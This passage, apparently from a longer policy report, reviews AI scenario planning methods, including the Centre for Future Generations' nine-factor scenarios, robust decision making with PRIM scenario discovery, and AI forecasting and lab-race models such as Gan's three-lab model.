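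The broad set is meant to be a common starting point for departments to adapt. The Department of Health and Social Care treated high capability as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reinterpreted access, for example, as the health system's ability to deploy AI at scale, then asked clinicians, regulators and outside experts whether the results were credible. This must have taken much less work than starting afresh. But the department dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, so it could not test whether a plan that relied on very capable AI would still work if AI turned out less capable than expected.

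### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 parameters, meaning factors that could change a major policy or investment. It kept nine, preferring those that were fairly independent of one another and neither remote causes nor late consequences. Each of the nine is phrased as a question, with a threshold for answering "yes".

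| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably carries out tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent catastrophes such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work |
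| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with over 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating rivalry | The US and China have both launched AI projects of over $10 billion to beat the other |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding limit on the most powerful AI |

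Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked at pairs and triplets and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Judging relevance leaves a planner much more discretion than judging consistency. For example, the Centre says it left out powerful open models that cause no large-scale misuse, although it thought them plausible, because misuse matters more to policymakers. The formula it printed for this rule excludes the opposite case, in which guardrails fail, presumably by mistake.

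Other rules exclude more than the Centre seems to have intended. One removes every combination in which AI research is not automated and alignment is unsolved, on the grounds that alignment matters less when AI is weaker. But both conditions held in early 2025. Taken literally, the rule means that the only remaining scenarios without automated AI research are those in which alignment has been solved.

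Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. An American front-runner would by definition be at least a year ahead of China, so the front-runner in the excluded scenarios would have to come from somewhere else, most obviously China. A European government would surely want to consider that case.

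The last printed rule excludes scenarios in which the US and China are in an escalating race but AI research is not automated. The Centre reasons that AI would not become a national security priority without explosive progress. This seems hasty, since governments often arm themselves against what they expect a rival to have.

These four rules alone would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes by discussing which kinds of world were "must-have" and whether changing one factor made a real difference to the story. If there were no further rules, discussion narrowed the set far more than the rules did. Somebody has to decide which scenarios are worth reading about, but listing 512 combinations can make the final choice look more systematic than it was.

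The next stage, in which the Centre invited 20 experts to criticise its drafts, was probably more valuable. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry, whereas GO-Science had consulted staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The drafts had assumed that a state-backed race between the US and China would end in acute conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, tense standoff was possible instead, and the final version includes both endings. The nine factors could not have distinguished these endings, because both start from the same combination of factors.

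The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The accompanying figures, such as growth in training compute of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, were added after the stories were written. The figures help readers compare the scenarios but can't show whether a story is coherent.

### Where the shocks went

Some of the 16 factors that the Centre dropped are the ones planners worry about most. It classed them as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effect on other factors:

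- **Discontinuous take-off:** a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in less than a month. The Centre says this mostly raises the chance of misalignment.
- **A Taiwan chip disruption:** China invades, blockades or quarantines Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. This could slow the growth of computing power and worsen the race with the US.
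- **A global economic crisis:** AI developers struggle to raise money, so automated research is less likely to arrive this decade.

The Centre also dropped job loss as "downstream", a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. GO-Science instead made it a separate factor. Two of its scenarios have the same capability but different unemployment, which is a good reason to treat job loss separately.

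Leaving out upstream causes avoids counting their effects twice. If a Taiwan crisis matters only because it slows AI and sharpens rivalry, a matrix with axes for the speed of AI and rivalry already includes its effects. But a crisis would also affect a government in ways unrelated to AI. A blockade of Taiwan would disrupt trade and tie up diplomats as well as cut off chips. Similarly, a one-month jump to superintelligence would be a problem even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because no ministry can hire staff or pass a law in a month.

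Two of the shocks also appear in the scenarios. Taiwan appears in Hot War, one of the endings of Arms Race, and an American recession helps to cause the slowdown in Plateau. Each shock is therefore tied to one kind of world, and the set would not prompt its users to ask what happens if a recession hits during a take-off, when the government most needs to spend.

### Back to two axes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces the five finished scenarios with "two key variables": whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many develop advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) plots the scenarios on the same two axes and calls the placement approximate. This follows the frames reading of a matrix and is a reasonable way to introduce ten endings to a busy reader.

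However, neither axis of the drawing shows whether governments respond to danger by cooperating or by racing, and the diplomacy budget depends on that difference. In the Centre's projections, the ability of AI to do AI research follows the same path in Diplomacy and Arms Race until 2027. An AI accident then slows progress in Diplomacy, while a state-backed project speeds it up in Arms Race.

### How many factors are enough?

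In an essay on scenario planning written for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, Corin Katzke estimates that people can reason through at most about four to six factors without a computer, depending on how many values each one has. Katzke calls these factors "strategic parameters", a term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas for features of the world that determine which policies are appropriate or can work. Katzke also notes that one actor may be able to change a condition that another must treat as fixed, as with workers' readiness in the World Economic Forum's matrix.

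Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law used factors that combine in 486 ways, so they examined most of the factors one at a time. This misses how the factors interact. For instance, a later arrival of human-level AI may look better when timing is considered alone, but an earlier arrival might be preferable if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 possible combinations. They asked experts to forecast each parameter and used a computer to find the four scenarios that best matched clusters in the answers. This reduces the combinations to a manageable number, but Katzke points out that the four scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. The method also seems poor at finding surprises, since it leaves out any future that no cluster of experts expects.

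Sullivan and Feldman (2026) use three factors and keep all eight combinations. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in January, they consider whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the lead. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser until 2025, and the essay gives the US government specific advice for each combination. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, it advises the US to tighten export controls on chips as far as it can enforce them. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, the same controls bring less benefit and may even hold back the spread of American systems.

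The eight worlds aren't equally stable. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the US reached superintelligence, so a world with American superintelligence and a relaxed China might last only weeks. They also acknowledge that export controls affect how easy copying is, so one axis partly depends on the policy they are testing. Still, they keep all eight worlds. Unlike GO-Science, they tell officials to choose the world they think most likely, hedge against the worst ones and update the odds as evidence arrives. The drawback is that the worlds lack detail. For example, none of the axes covers job losses.

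Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues argue in *N-Factorial Scenarios* (2024) that the two ends of an axis are often not true opposites. Their example is a published matrix on digital technology whose axes run from active government to laissez-faire, and from one style of management to another. Each end can be present or absent independently of the other, so the matrix contains four yes-or-no factors and 16 possible combinations, but it shows only four. The other 12 include a world where all four factors are present and a "null scenario" where none of them matters.

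Their proposal is easy to apply to the matrix for the £1 billion budget, which has an axis running from a race between the US and China to shared limits on AI. The US and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons and signed treaties about them in the same decades, so "Are they racing?" and "Have they agreed limits?" should be separate questions. The null scenario is also useful, because a war or a financial crash could easily matter more to a government by 2035 than anything on its list of AI factors. Roth and colleagues accept that a two-by-two matrix is enough when the ends of each axis are true opposites. However, they offer little help with choosing among the combinations.

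A government that borrows one of these scenario sets could check for missing futures by asking the advocate of each spending option to name the combination of conditions in which that option would matter most. The advocate for inspectors might name very capable AI under a treaty that some signatories are breaking, and the advocate for cyber defence might name a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone else. If the set includes no scenario with that combination, the government should write one before using the set to divide the money.

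## How to run a robust decision making analysis

Asking each option's advocate when that option would matter most is a quick way to find missing futures, but it relies on what the advocate can imagine. In robust decision making (RDM), people say what an option should achieve, and a computer searches for the conditions in which it falls short. Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, calls this running the analysis "backwards". People usually agree on what the future will probably be like and then choose the best policy for it, which works well when uncertainty is limited. RDM starts from a proposed policy, so an adviser who puts the chance of a jump in AI abilities at 2% can work on the same analysis as one who puts it at 50%.

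People and the computer divide the work as follows.

| Step | What people do | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the decision | List the uncertainties, options and measures of success, and set the standard an option must meet | Nothing yet |
| Run the options | Set a range for each uncertain factor | Draws the futures and calculates how each option does in each one |
| Find the failures | Choose among candidate scenarios and name them | Labels each run a success or a failure and searches for conditions that most failures share |
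| Compare trade-offs | Judge how much protection is worth buying | Calculates how each option does inside and outside the scenario |
| Revise | Invent better options | Runs them through the futures again |

The group repeats these steps until nobody can suggest an improvement that is worth its cost, or until the decision is due.

### Framing the decision

RAND's analysts sort the contents of a decision into four lists, labelled XLRM. X is for uncertainties outside the decision maker's control (from "exogenous"); L is for policy levers, or options; R is for the relationships that connect the uncertainties and levers to outcomes; and M is for measures of success. The table fills in the lists for the £1 billion AI budget and for a real study, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal that the US should get 25% of its electricity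 and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, to find out under what conditions it would become unacceptably expensive.

| List | AI budget | Renewable energy study |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Speed of AI progress, rivalry between states, the balance between attack and defence, and others | Nine factors, including the supply of cheap biomass and how drivers respond to fuel prices |
| L: levers | Testing, safety research, cyber defence, help for workers, diplomats and inspectors | The 25% requirement |
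| R: relationships | A model linking spending to outcomes, which somebody would have to build | An existing simulation of energy markets |
| M: measures | Unemployment, losses from cyberattacks, deaths in a catastrophe | Economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions |

The X list can be long, since another factor only adds a column to the sample. The group that built the matrix for the AI budget dropped the balance between cyber attack and defence, but in RDM they could keep it as a tenth factor. The computer can't find a failure caused by a factor that nobody listed, so the group still needs outsiders who disagree with it.

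The M list needs a standard as well as a measure. The computer can calculate "losses from cyberattacks", but it can't label a run a failure until somebody says, for example, that losses above £5 billion a year are unacceptable. R is the hardest list to fill for AI because the effect of spending on outcomes is in dispute.

### Drawing the futures

For each factor on the X list, people choose a lowest and a highest value. Bryant and Lempert used a range of 450 million to 1,000 million tons for the supply of low-cost biomass, which is plant material that producers can burn or turn into fuel. A computer then picks combinations of values from these ranges, and each combination is one future. Bryant and Lempert ran 882 futures, because trying ten values of each of their nine factors in every combination would have taken a billion runs.

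The 882 futures come from Latin hypercube sampling. The computer divides each factor's range into 882 equal slices and picks one value from each. It then shuffles each factor's list of values and combines the first value from every list into one future, the second values into another, and so on. The sampled values cover each factor's range evenly, without the clumps and gaps that ordinary random draws leave.

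The 882 runs cover combinations of factors much more thinly than single factors. Splitting each of the nine ranges into high and low halves gives 512 combinations, so there are fewer than two runs per combination on average.

Analysts normally run every option through the same futures, so that no option gets an easier set. Five portfolios in 1,000 futures would take 5,000 runs. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, describes a study of the Colorado River by the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states that used 24,000 futures. These futures combined 1,000 climate projections with several projections of water demand and different assumptions about how future officials would behave. The analysts used the bureau's river model and scored the results on 26 measures.

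Analysts who face deep uncertainty typically give every value in a factor's range the same weight, according to *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2020). This is a sensible way to search because it covers the whole range, but the equal weights are easy to mistake for probabilities, and they are a poor description of what anyone believes.

Suppose a group thinks AI could speed up AI research by anything from 1 to 100 times. If the computer spaces the futures evenly across that range, about half have a speed-up above 50. If it spaces them evenly by doublings, so that 1 to 2 gets as many futures as 50 to 100, about half have a speed-up above 10. The group knows no more about AI in one case than in the other, so if a portfolio fails in 30% of the sampled futures, that doesn't mean it has a 30% chance of failing.

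### Peeling away the successes

The runs produce a table with one row per run, listing the value of every factor and the result. In the renewable energy study, Bryant and Lempert counted a run as a failure if its cost was among the worst 10%, which gave 89 failures. A minister would learn very little from reading 89 rows of nine numbers. Scenario discovery looks for a few simple conditions that describe most of those rows.

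Most analysts do this with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It works on a "box", which is a set of limits on the factors, such as "biomass supply below 756 million tons and biomass price above $150". With nine factors and a slice size of a tenth, it goes like this:

1. Start with a box that contains all 882 runs. About 10% of them are failures.
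2. For each factor, calculate what would be left after removing the tenth of runs with the lowest values, and then after removing the tenth with the highest values. Nine factors give 18 possible cuts.
3. Make the cut that leaves the largest share of failures among the remaining runs. If the removed slice contained no failures at all, 794 runs would remain with all 89 failures among them, and the share would rise from 10.1% to 11.2%.
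4. Repeat on the smaller box, and keep a record of every box along the way.
5. Stop when few runs remain. Then check whether adding a thin slice back on any side would improve the box, a step known as pasting.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does limited harm. A common alternative, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), splits the runs in two, then keeps splitting the parts until it has sorted every run into a group. It needs less attention from the analyst but tends to produce many groups. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the search on Bryant and Lempert's data. There, CART divided the 882 runs into eight groups, and the failures were spread over five of them.

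The rule for choosing a cut needs care when some factors are categories. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, give an example with 110 runs, 30 of them of interest, and two factors. One factor takes the values a, b or c, and the other is a number between 0 and 2. The simple rule makes the cut that gives the largest immediate rise in the share of interesting runs. Here it removes a whole category, which discards many runs, five of them interesting. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen instead divide the rise by the number of runs removed, and this rule cuts a thin slice off the numerical factor. In a test with 20,000 runs of a European energy model, the adjusted rule did better.

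This would matter for AI, where many factors are yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a treaty. A single cut on that factor could remove half of the runs.

### Coverage, density and a box that people can read

An analyst judges a box by two ratios:

- **Coverage** = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- **Density** = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

A box has high coverage if it contains most of the futures in which the option fails, and high density if the option fails in most of the futures it contains. Peeling usually raises density and lowers coverage, because it eventually removes some failures too.

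The remaining criterion is interpretability, or how easily people can understand and use the box. It has no agreed formula. In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) asks only for some number that falls as an analyst adds boxes or restricts more factors, and says that no all-purpose formula combines the three criteria. Kwakkel (2018) points out in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* that PRIM itself optimizes only density, and that the analyst considers coverage and interpretability afterwards, when choosing among the recorded boxes.

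The EMA Workbench tutorial includes enough figures to show what that choice involves. Its results differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because it uses different software, but the conclusions are the same.

| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Limits on three factors | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Limits on four factors | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
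| Limits on six factors | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

Every run inside the six-factor box is a failure, but the box leaves out half of the failures and few people could remember its definition. The best box depends on how the group plans to use it. If the government intends to take an expensive emergency measure whenever the scenario appears, it needs high density to avoid false alarms. If it wants to know when it can safely relax, it needs high coverage.

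Bryant and Lempert looked closely at the box with four factors. These were its limits:

| Factor | Range sampled | Range inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | Below 756 million tons |
| Price of biomass once the cheap supply runs out | $90 to $200 a ton | Above $150 a ton |
| Response of transport demand to price (elasticity) | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.2 |
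| Production cost of biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit | Above $73 per unit |

An elasticity of −0.4 means that a 10% rise in price reduces demand by about 4%. So the story is that the 25% goal becomes very costly when cheap biomass is scarce, other biomass is expensive, and people keep driving despite higher prices. Bryant and Lempert had to write that story themselves, because PRIM produces only the limits.

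Two tests can help show whether the limit on biofuel production cost, which barely restricts anything, is real. In a resampling test, the analyst reruns PRIM on random parts of the data and counts how often each factor comes up. In the tutorial, biomass supply, biomass price and elasticity came up in all ten repeats, production cost in nine, and none of the other five factors in more than two. The other test estimates how likely PRIM would be to restrict a factor by chance. For production cost, the 2010 article reported a probability of 0.19, which is too high by the usual standards to rule out chance.

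The tutorial therefore drops that limit, which gives policymakers one fewer number to remember. This adds eight runs to the box, only one of them a failure, so density falls from 77% to 72% while coverage hardly changes. The remaining 21 failures are scattered among the 787 runs outside the box, and PRIM found no second box that was good enough to use.

### Scenarios as results

In a matrix, experts use their judgement to choose scenarios as inputs to the analysis. In RDM, Lempert argues, scenarios should "emerge from analysis". The three factors in the renewable energy box serve the same purpose as a matrix's axes, but PRIM selected them from nine because they separated the futures where the policy was very expensive from those where it wasn't.

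The numerical limits also keep people from interpreting the same scenario differently, which can happen with matrices. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) followed a government-sponsored scenario exercise in which the participants split into three groups with contradictory readings of the same axes, and each group published its own report. With a limit such as $150 a ton for biomass, people can still disagree about whether the price will exceed it, but they will agree on what the limit means.

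Lempert slightly overstates the contrast, though, because experts still chose the nine factors, their ranges, the model and the definition of failure. RDM moves their judgement to an earlier stage, where it is easier to inspect. Changing that judgement means rerunning the analysis instead of rewriting the stories.

Tying scenarios to a policy also limits their use. The box describes the conditions under which the 25% requirement fails, and a different energy policy would have a different box. Similarly, a group testing a retraining scheme would discover different scenarios from a group testing cyber defence. One set of RDM scenarios therefore could not serve every department in the way the Government Office for Science intended its AI scenarios to.

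### Weighing the trade-offs and trying again

Once the group has a scenario, it has to decide whether protecting against it is worth the money. RAND worked on this decision in 2007 with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. Two years earlier, the agency had adopted a plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water by 2025, without considering climate change. The analysts simulated the plan in 200 futures that varied six factors.

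Three of the factors explained most of the shortages. The plan did poorly if rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the groundwater fell by at least 3%, and the recycling programme missed its target. The analysts called this scenario "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling".

Spending more on saving water and refilling the groundwater would protect the agency in that scenario but leave it with costly surpluses in many others. The analysts calculated that extra efficiency measures were worth buying immediately if the scenario's probability was above 25%. Combined estimates from climate models, staff and local stakeholders put it at about 30%. The analysts used probabilities only at this late stage, and only for one scenario, so nobody had to argue about the odds of factors that didn't affect the decision.

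None of the fixed plans looked robust, because the estimate was so close to the threshold. The analysts and managers then designed plans in which the agency makes certain investments only if it observes specified changes, and repeated the whole analysis on them.

*Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) presents an earlier RAND analysis in which the renewable energy goal was revised in a similar way. The analysts changed the rule to allow unlimited ethanol from corn, to count energy savings towards the 25%, or both. In a further version they added a "safety valve", a limit on how much compliance could cost. They also tried simply lowering the target, which greatly reduced spending but could reduce the benefits too.

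A revision can improve results on one measure by worsening them on another, so the group has to check all its measures after each revision. It can compare the options by regret or by another measure of robustness.

### What can go wrong

The line between success and failure is the easiest part of the analysis to criticise. If the worst 10% of runs are failures by definition, even an excellent policy will fail in a tenth of its runs. Taking the line from outside the analysis avoids this problem. The water agency's line was obvious because customers either have enough water or don't. For the AI budget, a department could use the level of unemployment at which its welfare system would run out of money. Where no natural limit exists, analysts can draw the line in several places and see whether the same factors keep coming up. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter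 Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) also mentions setting limits on several measures at once, which would suit a government that cares about both jobs and deaths.

The ranges come from judgement too, and they affect every number that follows. In Bryant and Lempert's renewable energy study, all three important conditions extend to the edge of the sampled ranges. The failures occur where cheap biomass is scarcest, biomass prices are highest and the response to price is weakest. Worse futures probably lie just outside those ranges. When a box touches an edge, the analyst should widen the range and run the model again. It also helps to start with the widest range that any of the disputing experts will defend, and to discuss how plausible a failure is after finding it. For AI, the range for the speed of progress should include the most extreme expert view, even if the rest of the group finds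 it implausible.

Boxes can also be unstable, meaning that another sample of futures from the same model would give a different box. Each cut depends on the few runs in a thin slice. By the time the renewable energy box had shrunk to 87 runs, a slice of a tenth of them contained about nine. Arzamasov and Böhm give the variance of the estimated share of failures in a slice as μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the true share and n is the number of runs in the slice. With μ at one half and n at nine, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is about 17 percentage points, which can easily make PRIM cut the wrong side.

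Resampling shows whether this has happened, and more runs make it less likely. Frey, Cao and colleagues estimate in *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems* that a robust energy study needs well over 100 runs. They did more than 11,000 for the German power system.

Some models are too slow to run as many times as PRIM needs. For these, Arzamasov and Böhm train a machine-learning model on the runs that analysts have time for, use it to predict the results of many more futures, and apply PRIM to the predictions. In tests on a simulated electricity grid and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of runs needed by 75% on average. I would be more cautious about using it for rare disasters, because if the real runs miss a small group of terrible futures, the predictions will miss it too.

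PRIM works poorly when the failures don't fit into a box. Its limits apply to one factor at a time, so it can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps. Diagonal boundaries are likely with AI. For example, a cyber defence programme might fail whenever attackers improve faster than defenders, whether both improve quickly or slowly. ter Horst and colleagues discuss algorithms that cut at an angle, but the conditions these produce are weighted sums of several factors, which are hard to explain to a minister. The one they tested didn't outperform PRIM and CART.

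A simpler remedy is to make the comparison itself a factor, such as the ratio of attackers' rate of improvement to defenders'. RAND's 2009 study of natural gas in Israel found that the ratio between the costs of imported liquefied gas and gas from the country's own deep-water fields explained most of the difference between the strategies.

The most serious weakness is dependence on one model. Coverage of 76% means 76% of the failures the model can produce. The model in the 2008 analysis represented the year 2025 but not how the energy system got there, and it left out how the requirement might encourage companies to develop new technologies.

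Analysts can repeat the work with a different model, if one exists, to see whether the same option fails for the same reasons. Lempert also recommends asking after each round which factors missing from the model could break the proposed strategy, and adding a simple model of those factors if no detailed one is available. In the Colorado River study, the plans that adapted to changing conditions still failed in the driest futures. More drastic policies, such as relying much more on markets to reallocate water, might have helped there, but judging them would have required an economic model as well as the river model.

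## Which models of AI can be explored

An RDM analysis needs a model that links options to outcomes, as the Bureau of Reclamation's river model did in the Colorado River study. Several computer models of AI exist, and all have uncertain factors that an analyst could vary, but most contain no options. They calculate dates from growth rates, so running one many times would not show a government how to divide £1 billion.

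### Models that forecast dates

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, is an early example. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The model uses "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the quality of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In the simulation, investment grows and AI takes over more of the work as it improves, and the median estimate was three years.

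With its original settings, Davidson's model put human-level AI around 2040. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updating those settings for the faster growth seen since then gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In the group's own model, AI first takes over coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, then improves itself without human help. The inputs include the growth of computing power and research staff, and the outputs are mostly dates for each milestone. Only some of the input values come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses.

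The group's previous model had forecast that coding would be fully automated three to five years sooner. Most of the change came from new equations. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly by correcting a bug. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need as well as researchers' labour. An analyst who had varied every number in the old model but left its equations alone might have missed these changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thinks disputes about how to model the later stages currently matter more than evidence about particular values.

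Smaller models are easier to explore. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, points out that changing a single parameter in the larger model can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In the smaller model, two factors matter far more than the rest: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much better AI has to get before it can take over more of the research. The model gives dates after 2036 only when both are near the unfavourable end of their ranges. This result closely resembles a discovered scenario with two limits, although METR didn't use RDM to find it.

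The model includes no policy options, but an analyst could add one. It assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 each year until 2029, so they could represent a treaty limiting AI chips as a lower growth rate.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to simulate the training of the leading AI system, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that cut the computing power available for AI development. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That suits RDM, because analysts need a forecast without a policy before they add one. The model's output is still a date, however, and a policy that delays it is only worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time.

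The same update includes a three-parameter model simple enough to work through by hand. It starts from "uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies write code with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 now, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation comes at an uplift of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 for present uplift, it takes 44 months. With the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and the doubling time of 3.5 months that the project derived from such surveys, it takes 9 months. A government would want to know what it could do within 9 months that would still be sensible if full automation took 44, and the model doesn't address that question.

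### An economic model

*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, connects AI progress to the wider economy. Its main drivers are computing power, better algorithms and automation, and its outputs are macroeconomic. Users can change both the parameters and a set of policy interventions on a website, so *GATE* includes policy levers as well as uncertainties. That makes it the most natural starting point for testing policies to help workers. The AI Futures Project notes that *GATE*'s creators don't claim it is a good model of the period after AI takes over AI research. A government worried about a sudden jump in AI abilities would need another model for those futures.

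### A race between three labs

Race models describe how competing developers respond to one another. A government changes those responses when it signs a treaty or funds safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that compete for one commercial prize and share one risk of catastrophe.

Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. At full speed the shares are 45%, 5% and 50%. The race starts when AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, 18 months later. A lab that does less capability research finishes later, but its computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the delay is smaller than the cut. With Gan's values, the length of the race in months is

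12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x))

where x is the percentage of computing power that goes to capability research. Halving x from 50 to 25 lengthens the race from 18 months to about 22.

Using a powerful model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab is therefore exposed for longer but knows more about safety at each level of capability. Gan sums the danger into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

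Labs race in spite of this because a lead improves their chances of winning. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Gan then works out how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept another month of delay. If one authority sets the research share for all three labs to maximise their joint value, it accepts any month that lowers H by more than 0.0025, which is the cost of receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab accepts the month only if H falls by

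Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.0025), κ is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival (0.075) and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). The first term comes to 0.0075, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds. The second comes to 0.075, which is the value of getting ahead. The total is 33 times the joint authority's figure.

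| Arrangement | Capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab must put 25% into safety research | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One lab almost stops, two keep racing | 35% at the other two | 20 months for those two | 57% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

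Gan doesn't give the lengths in the second and third rows, so they are calculated from the formula above. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real releases come late and reach foreign rivals. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so the labs in the model race as hard as before.

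This model is the closest yet to one that RDM could use for AI safety policy, because it has both options and a measure of success. But its 18 months and 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would use exactly half of their computing power for capability research. The risk of an unrestrained race is therefore an assumption, and the model estimates how far each policy would change it.

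### What an exploratory study would vary

Gan tested the model by changing one factor at a time, sometimes adjusting others to keep the model on its targets.

| Factor | Main value | Values tried | Risk if labs race | Risk under one rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% and 75% | 25% to 75% | 4% to 6% |
| Length of race at full speed | 18 months | 9 to 36 months | 66% to 79% | 4% to 10% |
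| Safety knowledge gained each month | 0.086 | 0.065 to 0.172 | 44% to 89% | 4% to 7% |
| Reward for arriving early (κ) | 0.075 | Half to double | 49% to 81% | 6% |
| Prize's share of industry value (π) | 50% | 25% to 75% | 49% to 81% | 6% |
| Number of labs | 3 | 2 to 5 | 53% to 81% | 6% |

An RDM study would draw values for all six factors together, and could add others, such as how fast computing power grows. It should also treat κ as uncertain. In several of the tests, Gan recalculates κ so that the labs still choose 50%. This makes sense for explaining a race assumed to be happening, but in RDM, recalculating κ would remove the futures where labs race harder or less hard. For example, if the race lasts 36 months at full speed, the risk stays at 75% when Gan recalculates κ and falls to 66% when κ keeps its main value.

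Some combinations have no solution of the kind Gan looks for. When the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle at 50%. When safety research is half as productive, Gan's search finds no outcome in which all three labs choose the same share. A program would probably return an error for such runs, but deleting them would be a mistake, since short races and weak safety research are the futures a government most needs to see.

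In the last column of the table, a common rule does well everywhere, so it would count as extremely robust under RDM. An analyst should be suspicious of this result, because every lab in the model obeys the rule, there are no foreign developers, and the labs' payoffs ignore what customers lose when progress almost stops for nearly six years. Gan acknowledges that a lab that cheated in secret would improve its odds of winning the prize. Before using the model to test a treaty, an analyst would have to add at least the amount of computing power outside the rule and the time it takes to catch a cheat.

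The model is more useful for the safety research in the £1 billion budget. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if the labs hadn't responded by racing faster. Nobody knows how much that 25% would cost, but an analyst could treat the effect of the money as another uncertain factor. They could let £200 million raise productivity by anything from nothing to 25%, then find how large the gain must be for the money to do more good there than elsewhere. RAND looked for a similar threshold for the Californian water agency.

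### A rival model of the same race

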